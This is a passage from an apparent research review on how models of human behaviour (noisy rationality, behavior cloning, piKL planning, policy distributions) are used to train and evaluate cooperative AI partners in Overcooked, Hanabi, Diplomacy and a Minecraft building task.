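However, λ applies in the same way to all errors that are equally bad. Suppose people often overlook the shortcut but almost never take a wrong turn that is just as bad. With enough data, the clone will reflect this difference, but planning reduces the odds of both mistakes by the same factor. Using a small λ amounts to assuming that people notice whatever the search program finds.

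Like β, λ has to suit the scale of the rewards. Jacob and colleagues set λ much higher in Hanabi, where the estimated values range from −25 to 25, than in Diplomacy, where they range from 0 to 1.

### What planning adds to a clone

Jacob and colleagues measured how often the model's most probable move was the one the person made. In chess, looking ahead with 50 simulated lines of play raised this rate from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated around 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for players around 1100. For professional Go games, it rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, although large samples make them reliable. The gain in strength was much larger. With some settings, the model predicted people better than the clone did and also beat the clone in more than 90% of games.

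The pattern across ratings supports the explanation that stronger players plan more deeply. The models also improved most at predicting players rated higher than those the clone had learned from. Planning may therefore help a designer whose recordings come mainly from weaker players, but it adds little to predictions of beginners.

The results for prediction were less favourable in Diplomacy, where no setting clearly improved accuracy. With λ = 0.1, the model was as accurate as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the clone. The penalty has to stay in place for this to work. Jacob and colleagues tested an agent that started from a human clone and then trained by self-play without it, and that agent predicted only 37.8% of the orders people gave to their units. An agent trained from scratch predicted 29.1%.

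In Hanabi, the people in the recorded games averaged 15.88 points. Two copies of the clone averaged only 8.81 when they chose moves at random according to its probabilities, because a pair can lose all its points through a few unlikely blunders. When they always chose the most probable move, they scored above the human average.

With λ = 10 and moves still chosen at random, the combined model averaged 15.23, close to the human figure, and predicted people's moves about as well as the clone did. With λ = 2, its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, to 62.4%, but its average rose to 21.63. A model can therefore predict single moves almost as well as a clone while playing far better than people do. A designer who chose λ by accuracy alone could easily get a partner whose skill doesn't match that of people.

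### Eight models of a Minecraft builder

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds of human model in one task in *AssistanceZero*. A person follows a blueprint to build a house in a simplified version of *Minecraft*. An AI assistant can also place and break blocks, but it can't see the blueprint and has to work out the design from what the person does. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and over 20,000 actions, most of which are unavailable at any given moment.

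Researchers call this an assistance game, in which the two players share a reward but only the person knows at first what it is. To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models of the person, who could see the blueprint.

Two of the human models were based on reward alone. One used proximal policy optimization with a bonus for randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero, the self-play and search method used for chess and Go. Three were clones trained on data from people building alone, from people building with an experienced human assistant, or from both. The last three used piKL to combine each clone with planning.

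There were only 18 recorded building sessions, by five people. The table gives the results for the reward-based models and for the clone and piKL models that used all 18.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Boltzmann | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
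| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with planning | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The clone predicted the next action best, yet after ten minutes it had built only half as much as people. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate as the clone builds. Planning made predictions slightly less accurate but brought the building pace close to that of real people. The reward-based models built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly.

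The approximate Boltzmann model's score probably makes noisy rationality look weaker than it is. A uniform distribution over 20,000 actions has a cross-entropy of about 9.9, which is better than the model's 12.23. Since a Boltzmann model with β = 0 is uniform, one with a fitted β would have scored no worse than about 10. The model in the table was overconfident, and the table reports it at only one value of β. By contrast, Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the combined model by comparing it with people's actions and building speed. A fairer test would fit β in the same way. The Boltzmann model might well still score worse, but by a smaller margin.

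Tuning shows the same trade-off as in Hanabi. In this version of piKL, the search setting c_PUCT serves the same purpose as λ, and higher values keep the model closer to the clone. At 50, the cross-entropy for people building alone was 1.91, almost equal to the clone's, but the model had finished 65% of the house after ten minutes. At 10, it had finished 82%, with a cross-entropy of 2.28. Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30 because the model's pace was then closest to people's.

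The clones also used the person's past behaviour, through a memory of the session so far, which the researchers thought could help capture differences in skill between people. Without this memory, cross-entropy for people building alone rose from 1.89 to 2.13. Removing the previous action from the inputs had a larger effect, raising it to 2.40. Some of the benefit of history may therefore come from short-run patterns, such as continuing a row of blocks, rather than lasting personal habits.

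More varied data also helped. On sessions where people built alone, a clone trained only on such sessions scored 2.11 (lower is better), while one also trained on sessions with an assistant scored 1.89. With 18 sessions in all, the benefit of twice as much data outweighed the difference in conditions.

### Assistants trained with each model

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a separate assistant with each of the eight human models. In their training method, AssistanceZero, a network predicts the hidden blueprint and the person's next action, and a search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. They tested every assistant with every human model on 100 houses per pair, and recorded how much of each house the pair finished and how many blocks the human model placed or broke.

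Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall on both measures, and those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. An assistant trained only with a fast, nearly faultless builder learns little about helping someone who hesitates and makes mistakes, and it may misread those mistakes as part of the design.

This is good evidence that the human model affects the assistant, but the test partners were the same eight models. Six were derived from recordings of the same five people, and three used piKL, so the comparison favours assistants trained with models of that family. The evidence would be stronger if real people had played with an assistant from each group.

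Only the assistant trained with the combined piKL model was next taken into a study with people. Sixteen participants each built one house five times. The first build was practice, and the other four were in varying order: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant that copied a human helper, and with an experienced human. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than alone (p < .05). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the human.

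Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If they broke one or two blocks of a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other excess blocks. The study shows that a human model based on 18 recordings can be used to train an assistant that is useful to new people. It doesn't show how much piKL contributed, because it didn't test assistants trained with a plain clone or a Boltzmann model.

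The task also suited the combined approach because participants were told to build from a blueprint, so the human model had their exact reward. If people designed a house as they went, their goals would change, and piKL's value estimates would be based on the wrong goals. The human model's search also treated the assistant as doing nothing, even when the two worked together. This may be one reason why its forecasts were less accurate for people who had help.

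### The price in computing

The policy distribution needs no human recordings, but it needs more training than a single policy. Laidlaw and Dragan used batches of 100,000 game steps. Early in training, their program gives small extra rewards for useful actions, such as putting an onion in a pot. It phased these out over 20 million steps for the policy distribution, compared with 2.5 million for an ordinary policy, because learning was slower. They also trained a separate distribution for each of the three kitchens, so a new kitchen requires more computing time rather than the new recordings a clone would need. Once the sequence model is trained, a forecast takes only one pass through a network.

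piKL does much of its computation when making predictions, because it has to search before it can assign probabilities. The Hanabi version simulated 10,000 continuations for each move. That is practical for analysing recorded games, but too slow for training an agent, which needs millions of responses from its partner. Hu and colleagues therefore used the search to generate a large set of games and trained a network to copy the play in them. They repeated the process with the improved network, always keeping the search close to the original human clone so that the play wouldn't drift away from human conventions. The final network responds without searching, so the agent could train with it as a partner.

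In the Minecraft task, the assistant also searches. It trained for about 8 million game steps, running 100 simulations per decision, and a piKL partner ran its own search as well. For play with people, Laidlaw and colleagues cut the assistant's search to 20 simulations per decision, roughly what an older gaming graphics card could run in real time.

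## Are human errors random or consistent?

A Boltzmann model treats each mistake as random and independent of earlier ones, while a behavior-cloned model or a policy distribution can represent a mistake that a person keeps making. Researchers can test which assumption is closer to the truth by comparing how well the models predict what people do. However, a Boltzmann model can predict poorly for several reasons, so a low score doesn't by itself show that people's errors are consistent.

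### What a repeated mistake costs

Suppose a person chooses between options worth 10 and 8 and always takes the 8. At β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives that choice a probability of 0.119, so its cross-entropy penalty is −ln 0.119, or 2.13 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per choice. A model that guesses at random gives the choice a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69 nats.

No other β helps. The penalty for the worse option is ln(1 + exp(2β)), which equals 0.69 at β = 0 and rises as β increases. The model therefore does best at β = 0, where it ignores the values and only matches a coin flip.

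If the person takes the worse option only a share p of the time, the average penalty is

ln(1 + exp(−2β)) + 2βp.

| Share of worse choices | Penalty at β = 1 | Penalty at β = 5 | Penalty at the best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.37 | 1.20 | 0.37 |
| 40% | 0.93 | 4.00 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 2.13 | 10.00 | 0.69 |

At β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts a person's choices better than a coin flip only if the person errs less than 28% of the time. At β = 5, the person must err less than 7% of the time. So the model can score worse than chance on someone who usually chooses well if its β is too high.

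The formula contains the share of errors but not their order. For example, 100 people might each take the worse option on a random 12% of occasions, while in another group of 100, 12 people always take it and 88 never do. At β = 1, the Boltzmann model's average penalty is 0.37 for both groups. No model can do better on the first group, but a model that remembers each person's first choice can predict all later choices in the second group. The evidence for personal habits would therefore be that a model predicts better with memory than without it, not that the Boltzmann model scores badly.

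### Wrong noise or wrong reward

The 2.13-nat penalty shows that the model's reward and its assumption about errors can't both be right, but not which one is wrong. If the person gets an extra 4 from the supposedly worse option, its true value is 12, and correcting the reward lowers the same Boltzmann model's penalty to 0.13 nats.

Almost any behaviour is noisily rational under some reward. Suppose a policy π gives every action at least a small probability, and the reward for each action is (1/β) ln π(a | s). The action probabilities in each situation add up to one, so the soft value of every situation is (1/β) ln 1 = 0. Future situations then add nothing to the value of an action, and the Boltzmann policy for this reward is exactly π. Noisy rationality is therefore testable only if something other than the person's behaviour fixes the reward.

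Laidlaw and Dragan warn that a system will infer the wrong rewards if its model of people can't explain their errors, as in the example of the walker who had never noticed the shortcut.

Theories of consistent error can be too flexible as well. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) tests whether people in choice experiments follow a simplified rule exactly or maximise utility with some noise. One rule was compatible with the choices of 91.5% of subjects in one experiment. But a rule that permits many patterns of choice will also fit people who choose at random, so the paper simulates random choosers and discards any fit that they could plausibly have matched. The paper offers little hope of a definitive answer that applies everywhere.

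Overcooked is a better test than most because the rules determine the score, but players may care about things other than points, such as pressing fewer keys. The value of an action also depends on what the partner will do, and Laidlaw and Dragan used a single policy for both cooks when they computed their Boltzmann model. A player who waits for a slow partner may be acting sensibly, even if the wait is a mistake under the model.

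### Simulated people with habits

Laidlaw and Dragan began with simulated people in their apple-picking grid world. Each person has a usual side for passing the obstacle on the way to the tree and a usual side for the way back. A consistency value sets how often they follow these habits. At 0.5 they choose a side at random on every trip, and at 1 they always take their usual side.

If the two ways round are equally long, a model without memory gives each a probability of one half, and its penalty for the choice of side is 0.69 however consistent the person is. A model that knows the person's habit can lower this penalty to zero at a consistency of 1 and to 0.33 at 0.9, but only to 0.56 at 0.75, so there is little to gain from learning a habit that someone keeps three times in four.

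The policy distribution predicted the most consistent simulated people particularly well. It also beat the Boltzmann model at a consistency of 0.5, where people have no favourite side for it to learn. Laidlaw and Dragan explain that the simulated people always walk straight to the tree and straight back. The Boltzmann model assigns some probability to their turning round halfway, whereas the policy distribution learns that they don't. This probably also explains part of its lead at higher consistency.

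The experiment shows that the method can detect habits, but the researchers had introduced those habits themselves. The habits may not even be errors, since the tree and the basket are in opposite corners and neither route between them seems worse.

### Predicting recorded cooks

Laidlaw and Dragan tested each model on real behaviour by having it predict the players' next actions in recordings of human pairs from the 2019 Overcooked study. The clone had learned from other recordings in the same kitchens, while the self-play, Boltzmann and policy-distribution models had used no human data.

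In all three kitchens (Cramped Room, Forced Coordination and Coordination Ring), the self-play and Boltzmann models did no better than guessing at random among the six actions, which scores 1.79. The clone did much better, and the policy distribution came close to the clone when a transformer made the forecasts. The slower version, which estimates the player's policy directly, did worse than the transformer. Laidlaw and Dragan show the scores only as bars, without numerical values.

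They also show one situation from each kitchen that came up several times in a single game, with the player taking the same poor action each time. The policy distribution's forecast moved towards that action, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different one. These examples show that people do repeat mistakes in Overcooked, but not how often, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

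The clone uses only the current situation and can't learn a player's habits during a game, yet it predicted slightly better than the policy distribution, which is designed to do so. Many of the predictable errors must therefore be shared across players. The clone learns shared errors from its recordings, whereas the policy distribution has to infer them again for each new player.

The Minecraft experiment provides better evidence that memory helps. The clone built by Laidlaw and colleagues predicted people less well without its memory of the session.

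Watching one player is not enough to predict their actions well without some prior knowledge. Laidlaw and Dragan also tried a network that started from random values and learned from the player's actions as the game went on. It generally predicted worse than both the clone and the policy distribution.

### Most of the recorded actions were "stay"

People did nothing on most steps. The game runs at about 400 steps a minute, so a step lasts about 0.15 seconds, and few players press a key that often. A model can therefore score well just by giving "stay" a high probability. If players stay put 60% of the time, a model that always gives "stay" 60% and each of the other five actions 8% has an average penalty of 1.32. That is far better than the 1.79 for giving all six actions equal probability, even though the model uses no information about the cooking task.

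The Boltzmann model has the opposite problem. Its reward reflects what cooking requires, and nothing in it makes pauses common, since an unnecessary pause only delays the next soup. Laidlaw and Dragan noticed this and scored the models again after dropping every step on which the player stayed put and removing "stay" from the forecasts. This lowers the score for random guessing to ln 5, or 1.61.

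They also tested a version of the policy distribution that used no reward. It learned from the games of thousands of random policies, each with its own arbitrary habits, and then adapted to the player in the same way.

| Model | All actions | Without "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | No better than random | Better than before, but behind the clone and the policy distribution |
| Clone | Good | Good |
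| Policy distribution | Nearly as good as the clone | Cross-entropy similar to the clone's, accuracy slightly lower |
| Random habits, no reward | Close to the clone | Poor |

The last row matters most for the question of fairness. With all actions included, a model that had no information about the game's purpose scored close to the clone, largely because it kept predicting "stay". The scores for all actions therefore depend more on whether a model predicts that people will stand still than on how well it captures the way they cook.

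Idleness does meet the definition of systematic suboptimality, since players do it constantly and it costs them points. But it has a simple physical cause, and a designer could allow for it with one extra number e, the chance that the player does nothing on a given step:

P(stay) = e + (1 − e) × P_B(stay),

where P_B is the Boltzmann probability, and the probability of every other action shrinks by the factor 1 − e. A few minutes of play would be enough to estimate e. Laidlaw and Dragan did not try this, so the scores without "stay" are the fairer comparison. The Boltzmann model still comes behind the clone and the policy distribution there, by a margin that owes nothing to pauses.

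Forecasts were better at α = 0.2 than at α = 1, which Laidlaw and Dragan take as evidence that people are consistent. The same doubt applies here, because a low α also lets the model learn more quickly that a player often stands still.

### A β chosen for its soup

Laidlaw and Dragan used β = 10 for both the Boltzmann model and the policy distribution. They wanted the noisiest setting at which the models still earned a reasonable reward, and a lower β brought the return close to zero. Since they chose β by how well the models did the cooking task, a different value may predict people better.

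With the action values held fixed, the penalty for an action a is

ln Σ exp(β Q(a′)) − β Q(a).

At β = 0, this is the penalty for random guessing, and its slope is the average value of all available actions minus the value of the one the person took. So if people's actions are even slightly better on average than random key presses, some positive β predicts them better than chance. The values also change with β, because a noisier player gets less reward from any position, but β = 0 still gives random guessing. The finding that the Boltzmann model was no better than random therefore applies to β = 10, and a fitted β could not have done worse on the recordings used to fit it.

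Behavioural economists normally estimate β from people's choices. According to *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), their estimates lie between 4 and 16 when utilities run from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 10, that is 0.4 to 1.6, and a person would choose an option worth 10 over one worth 8 with a probability between 0.69 and 0.96. The estimates don't apply to Overcooked, where a suitable β depends on how much a single step changes the expected score.

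Fitting β would probably not fix the model completely. A soup takes dozens of correct steps, and a Boltzmann model noisy enough to fit individual key presses may rarely finish one. People make many imperfect key presses and still serve soup, probably because most of their lapses are harmless pauses, whereas the model's errors also include moves that undo progress. If so, a single β can match how often people err or how much they achieve, but not both.

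### The same choice twice

Laidlaw and Dragan support their assumption with two psychological studies, by Funder and Colvin (1991) and by Sherman and colleagues (2010). Both are personality research on how similarly a person behaves across situations. They make it plausible that people have habits, but they don't measure how often someone repeats a particular mistake in a task with a known reward.

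*Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) comes much closer to doing so. Its 65 participants played more than 150 short games with two slot machines. The first four plays of each game were compulsory, so the experimenters controlled what people knew before their first free choice. The experimenters presented every game twice, several minutes apart, without telling the participants.

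If errors are independent and a person picks the machine with the lower average payout with probability p, two identical games should produce different choices with probability

2p(1 − p).

If errors are random and occur with probability p = 0.12, a person who faces the same choice twice should choose differently 21% of the time. If something about the displayed payouts causes the error, the person should make the same choice both times, so the figure should be zero. The observed rate was between these predictions in every condition and differed significantly from both. Wang and Wilson estimate that what people saw determined at least 14% of the variability and that up to 86% was random, though some of that 86% may have causes unrelated to the display, such as a passing mood.

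This result favours noisy rationality more than the Overcooked recordings do. The errors are not independent, but treating them as independent may be a reasonable approximation in this task. However, the 14% leaves out some consistent behaviour, because Wang and Wilson fitted each participant's preferences for the machine on the right and for the machine they knew less about before dividing up the noise. A Boltzmann model based only on average payouts would count both preferences as error. The task also gives people a reason to vary their choices, because trying the other machine provides information. A cook who passes the same counter 50 times in a game of Overcooked has more chance to form a routine.

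How consistent people are may also depend on the kind of judgement. Earlier work had found that people are close to optimal at judgements that guide movement but have systematic biases in more cognitive ones. To explain this, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, ran six experiments in which people judged the average tilt of a set of striped patches. They argue that the biases arise because people don't allow for the noise they themselves add when combining several pieces of information. In a kitchen, this would suggest that consistent errors are more likely in decisions such as which pot to fill than in the steps towards it.

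### Which errors a fitted β can describe

*Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* separates random errors from consistent ones. Participants saw balls drawn from a jar and decided which of two jars they came from. The paper plots the share of choices for one jar against the strength of the evidence and fits an S-shaped curve. A sideways shift of the curve indicates bias, and a shallow slope indicates noise. The remaining scatter reflects particular sequences of balls that people treat differently even though the evidence is equally strong. Changing β in a Boltzmann model alters only the slope.

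Some random errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula either. *Noise in Cognition* distinguishes noise in people's estimates of the options from lapses, such as pressing the wrong key. Noisy estimates produce more errors when the options are close in value, as the Boltzmann model predicts, but a lapse can happen even when one option is much better. With options worth 10 and 0 and β = 1, the penalty for choosing the worse option once is 10 nats, so one such lapse in 20 choices adds half a nat to the average penalty, even if the lapses are independent.

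One comparison favours the Boltzmann approach. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) fitted several models to people's guesses about which of two cages a sample came from. One model assumes that people guess at random 38% of the time and otherwise follow Bayes' rule. It fitted badly, especially in easy cases, where it implies that people are wrong about 19% of the time. People's errors actually became rarer as the right answer became more obvious. A logit model, which has the same form as a Boltzmann choice between two options, fitted significantly better with the same number of parameters. However, the study compared two theories of error in a task without a partner, and it fitted the logit model to people's choices instead of setting its noise in advance.

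*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the Boltzmann formula but lets β vary from one judgement to the next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The method lowers β where a cognitive bias is likely, so that those choices have less influence on the inferred reward. This limits the damage from a bias, but lowering β can't make the Boltzmann model predict the biased choice.

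None of these studies fits β to people in a shared task and compares the fitted model with clones with and without memory. The Minecraft experiment comes closest, but it reports results for its Boltzmann-like model at only one setting.

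## Does the better predictor make the better partner?

Clones and the policy distribution predict recorded cooks better than the Boltzmann model does. This matters for an AI partner only if an agent trained with the better predictor also works better with people.

Theory guarantees this only for nearly perfect models. Suppose the model ĥ and the real person h would act differently with probability at most δ in any situation. As a step in a longer proof, Yu and colleagues show that swapping one partner for the other changes the expected return of any AI policy π by a limited amount:

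|J(π, h) − J(π, ĥ)| ≤ 2δR / (1 − γ)².

R is the largest reward available in one step, and γ is the discount rate, so a reward one step later is worth γ times as much. An agent trained with the model may overrate its own policy by up to the bound and underrate the best policy by up to the same amount, so its loss with the real person is at most twice the bound.

In Overcooked a soup is worth 20 points, and Laidlaw and Dragan used γ = 0.99, so the loss is at most 800,000δ. Even if a pair could serve a soup at every step, its discounted return would be only 2,000, so the guarantee is uninformative unless δ is below 1 in 400. The guarantee also requires the model to be accurate in every situation, while cross-entropy averages over the situations in the recordings.

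### Agents trained with each model

The 2019 user study compared a clone-trained agent with agents that had no model of people. A reviewer objected that research on human-robot interaction had already shown the benefit of not assuming a perfect human. Carroll and colleagues responded with an extra experiment, in which they trained an agent with a partner that chose both its subgoals (jobs such as fetching an onion) and its actions with noisy optimality. This agent did better than self-play but worse than the clone-trained agent.

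A cook who picks the wrong job wastes several steps on it, so noise in the choice of subgoals produces longer mistakes than noise in single key presses. The partner with noisy subgoals was probably more lifelike than a Boltzmann model that makes independent errors at each step, but it was still less useful than a crude clone.

Laidlaw and Dragan ran a broader comparison in Cramped Room, Forced Coordination and Coordination Ring. They trained agents with the same learning algorithm but three kinds of partner: a Boltzmann policy, a clone, and a policy drawn from the policy distribution at the start of each game. Each agent played 1,000 games from each starting position with a human proxy.

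The clone-trained agent beat both self-play and the plain clone in all three kitchens. Agents trained with the Boltzmann model mostly did poorly. Agents trained with the policy distribution beat the Boltzmann-trained agents in every kitchen and came close to the clone-trained agent, although they used no human data. The published confidence intervals cover variation between games, not between training runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

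In this experiment, the better predictors were also the better training partners. The policy distribution was slightly less accurate than the clone once Laidlaw and Dragan removed the "stay" actions, and they think this could explain why agents trained with it did not always beat the clone-trained agent, for example in Forced Coordination.

Another of their results is an exception to this pattern. Each policy in the distribution depends on a list of 1,000 random numbers, and Laidlaw and Dragan tried cutting the list to 100. The transformer trained on the smaller distribution predicted people as well as before, but agents trained with that distribution did worse with the proxy. Laidlaw and Dragan are not sure why the predictions didn't get worse. They also searched the smaller distribution for the policies that best fitted the human recordings, and none of these predicted as well as the transformer.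 A forecast can blend many policies even if no single one plays like the person, but the agent's partner in a training game has to be one of those policies.

They also separated prediction from coordination when they trained the clones. They stopped training each clone when two copies of it scored best together, not when it predicted people best. Training therefore took 150 passes through the data in Forced Coordination and 500 in Cramped Room.

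Similarly, the value of β with which the Boltzmann model predicts people best may produce a cook who hardly ever serves a soup. An agent that practises with such a cook would probably learn to do all the work itself. A fair test of noisy rationality would therefore need to tune β separately for prediction and for training, which Laidlaw and Dragan did not do.

In the Minecraft experiment too, the plain behavior-cloned model predicted people best, but the models with planning trained better assistants. Prediction scores are useful for spotting a very bad human model. Between two reasonably good ones, performance over a whole task seems to matter more than accuracy in predicting the next action.

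### Why memory added so little

Laidlaw and Dragan trained a second version of their agent that remembers its partner's actions, and were surprised that it performed about as well as the version without memory. The policy distribution predicts well because it learns a person's habits during the game, so they had expected memory to help the agent in the same way.

They suspect that such agents are hard to train. When they trained a policy with memory directly, it performed badly. They then took a recurrent network (one that carries information from step to step) that had already learned to predict partners from the distribution, and gave the agent the network's internal state as an extra input. Training became much more stable but still needed twice as many rounds.

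The design of the test could also explain the result. The proxy was a single clone with no memory, trained on many people's games, so it mixed their habits, and the agent gained little from remembering what the proxy did last time. Memory could still help the agent discover errors that most of the recorded players shared, but the agent could not benefit from learning one person's habits, which is the main reason to give it a memory. The result is therefore weak evidence about memory in games with people.

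### Can a clone stand in for people?

Laidlaw and Dragan justify their proxy by noting that, in the 2019 study, scores with it correlated well with scores with people. But the proxy may favour agents trained with clones. The clone and the proxy are trained on different recordings, but they use the same hand-designed inputs, kind of network and training method. If that method makes both of them freeze in certain spots, an agent trained with the clone will have practised with a partner that freezes where the proxy does.

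This bias makes the policy distribution's result more impressive, because its agent came close to the clone-trained one even though the test favored the latter. It also leaves some doubt about how badly the Boltzmann-trained agent would have done with people.

Yu and colleagues checked whether the 2019 clones play like the people they copy. For each game, they calculated the share of the onions that a given player put in the pots and the share of the soups that player delivered. A player who did all the cooking and none of the delivering would have shares of 1 and 0. They plotted both shares for human and clone games in three kitchens, and the clones' games covered only a narrow part of the human range.

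An agent can therefore do well with the proxy without being able to handle the ways people divide the work. The Counter Circuit scores suggest that this happens. The paired figures in the table are for the agent's two possible starting positions.

| Population the agent trained with | Score with the proxy | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 96 and 93 | 128 and 118 |
| Maximum entropy | 109 and 111 | about 134 |
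| Hidden preferences | 107 and 107 | about 155 |

The maximum-entropy agent matched or slightly outscored the hidden-preference agent when paired with the proxy, but scored about 20 points lower when paired with people, a difference of one soup per game. Yu and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the hidden-preference agent passing onions over the middle counter, which it did with people more often than any other agent did.

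The two columns can be compared by how they rank the agents, but not by the size of the scores. In the games with people, Yu and colleagues made the agents wait seven steps before each move, because volunteers had felt uncomfortable with faster partners. The human figures also come from about 12 people, who each played six games with every agent. Counter Circuit is one of the kitchens where the 2019 clones were poor copies, so the proxy may rank agents more reliably elsewhere.

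The results in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen offer limited reassurance. With the proxy, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 283 from one position and 204 from the other, a gap of 79 points. With people, the gap was only 18, 339 to 321. The proxy may be much weaker than people on one side of the kitchen. However, Yu and colleagues believe that all their agents reached the highest possible score with people there, which would also shrink the gap.

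Differences in how researchers train their agents can also outweigh the effect they are trying to measure. For Counter Circuit, the highest score with the 2019 proxy that Yu and colleagues could find in earlier papers was about 55. Their own version of the maximum-entropy method scored twice that with the same proxy. They had given the agent a memory, used 36 partners instead of 15, and updated it on games with many partners at once. A comparison of two human models is hard to trust unless the same team trained both agents with equal care.

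Even the proxies differ between studies. Carroll and colleagues made their clones take a random action when stuck, while Laidlaw and Dragan left that rule out. Without it, an agent that blocks the proxy may lose much more of the game, so the same agent could get different scores in the two studies. Researchers still use proxies, as in the 2026 work that guided clones with written descriptions, but the recent studies that trained agents across many kitchens tested them with people.

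### Failures that an average conceals

Even games with real people can miss rare failures. Suppose an agent scores zero in one game out of 100 and 200 points in the rest. The failures lower its average by only 2 points. If scores typically vary by 35 points from game to game, researchers would need about 2,450 games with each of two agents to bring the standard error of the difference down to 1 point. No Overcooked study with people has run close to that many games per agent in a single kitchen, yet in a product with many users the failure would occur constantly.

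In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) adapted the unit test from software engineering as a remedy. A unit test runs a program on an awkward input and checks the result. Their tests put an agent in an awkward situation where the right response is obvious to a person, and check whether the agent responds correctly within a time limit. The table gives an example of each type.

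| What the agent has to cope with | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual kitchen | A finished soup is on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| An unusual partner | The partner holds the same item and is closer to using it | Put the item down on a counter |
| A partner it can only understand by watching | The partner has stopped playing | Take over the partner's jobs |

They wrote several versions of each test because a trained agent may pass when a plate is on one counter and fail when it is on the next. They also played against trained agents to look for new weaknesses. They left out situations with more than one sensible response, which excludes some of the harder coordination problems.

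In four new kitchens, no agent trained by deep reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. Knott and colleagues also tested a hand-built planning agent at its most capable settings, and it passed 86% of the tests with unusual kitchens and 95% of those with unusual partners.

They also measured each agent's average reward with 20 artificial partners, and it sometimes changed in the opposite direction from the unit test results. In one experiment, they started practice games from situations in human recordings instead of from the normal opening position. Agents then passed more unit tests, but average reward stayed the same for those trained with clones and fell for those trained with hand-built partners. A researcher who looked only at reward would have rejected a change that made the agents more reliable in rare situations.

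The unit tests also have weaknesses. The planning agent passed 75% of the tests meant to require memory, although its only memory was a rule for getting unstuck. It did better on these tests than the trained agents, which did have memory. An agent can evidently pass many of them by behaving sensibly in the current situation. The tests also reflect what their designers thought might go wrong, so a high score doesn't rule out other failures.

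### Human-like, or only varied?

These measurements also bear on whether clones help because they resemble people or only because they expose an agent to more varied situations.

The 2019 results with a noisy partner partly support the idea that variety is enough, because training with that partner was better than self-play even though it was not a copy of anyone. Training with the clone was better still, but this further advantage would measure the value of resembling people only if the two partners were equally random and equally skilled. Laidlaw and Dragan's results are stronger support, since their policy distribution used no human data and was nearly as useful as a clone. Their results also suggest that the kind of variety matters. The agent trained with the Boltzmann partner, whose random errors are independent from step to step, did poorly. Partners drawn from the policy distribution,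 by contrast, differ from one another in consistent ways.

Knott and colleagues compared the two explanations more directly. As an alternative to clones, they built partners by hand that list the jobs to be done, choose one and move towards it. They call these theory-of-mind models because each partner can take account of what the other cook seems to be doing. Settings control how far ahead a partner plans, whether it sticks to its plan, how often it pauses, and how often it takes a worse step, with the probability given by a Boltzmann formula.

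An agent trained with one theory-of-mind partner earned almost the same average reward as an agent trained with one clone. Noisy rationality did much worse in Laidlaw and Dragan's experiment. The pauses may partly explain the difference, since a Boltzmann cook has no reason to stand still as often as people do. However, ten of the 20 test partners were clones and the other ten were theory-of-mind models, so the test favoured each agent in half of its games.

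The results changed when Knott and colleagues trained agents with populations. Replacing one clone with 20 improved the average reward and the unit test scores, even though the clones had learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random starting values. Replacing one theory-of-mind partner with a population mostly made no difference or did harm. The theory-of-mind population was much more varied than the clones, so it should have helped more if variety were all that mattered.

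Knott and colleagues speculate that the population of theory-of-mind partners was too varied for the agent to learn from. When they trained agents with each of 20 such partners separately, the results differed greatly, which suggests that agents learn very little from some of these partners. They also found that partners with random settings worked better than partners they had selected for variety. But increasing the population to as many as 500 partners slowly improved every measure, which is hard to explain if the problem was simply too much variety. A larger network or longer training might have removed the disadvantage.

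If clones help mainly by exposing the agent to more situations, then starting practice games from recorded situations should have a similar effect. In the experiment that tried this with an agent already training with clones, the unit test scores improved but the average reward did not. Starting from recorded situations also removed the one advantage that a single theory-of-mind partner had over a single clone, which was in tests with unusual kitchens. Some of what a different partner contributes therefore seems to be wider experience. The experiment lacked a comparison with a self-play agent that starts from the same recorded situations. The later OvercookedV2 experiments did something close to this with situations from games between artificial agents, and much of the difficulty with unfamiliar partners disappeared.

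Variety can also reduce competence. Yu and colleagues trained one agent only with partners that had hidden preferences, leaving out those that played for the real score. In Counter Circuit, this agent scored 94 and 100 with the proxy from the two positions, while the agent trained with the mixed population scored 107 from both. In the two simpler kitchens, the two agents did about equally well.

Training partners don't have to come from human data, as the policy distribution and the 2021 study of Fictitious Co-Play with 114 people both show. But arbitrary variety can fail to help, as it did with the theory-of-mind population. The most useful partners seem to be competent ones that differ from one another in ways that people do. Human recordings are one way to find those differences, and are probably most valuable when the designer can't guess what the differences are.

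## Which models hold up with little data or in new situations?

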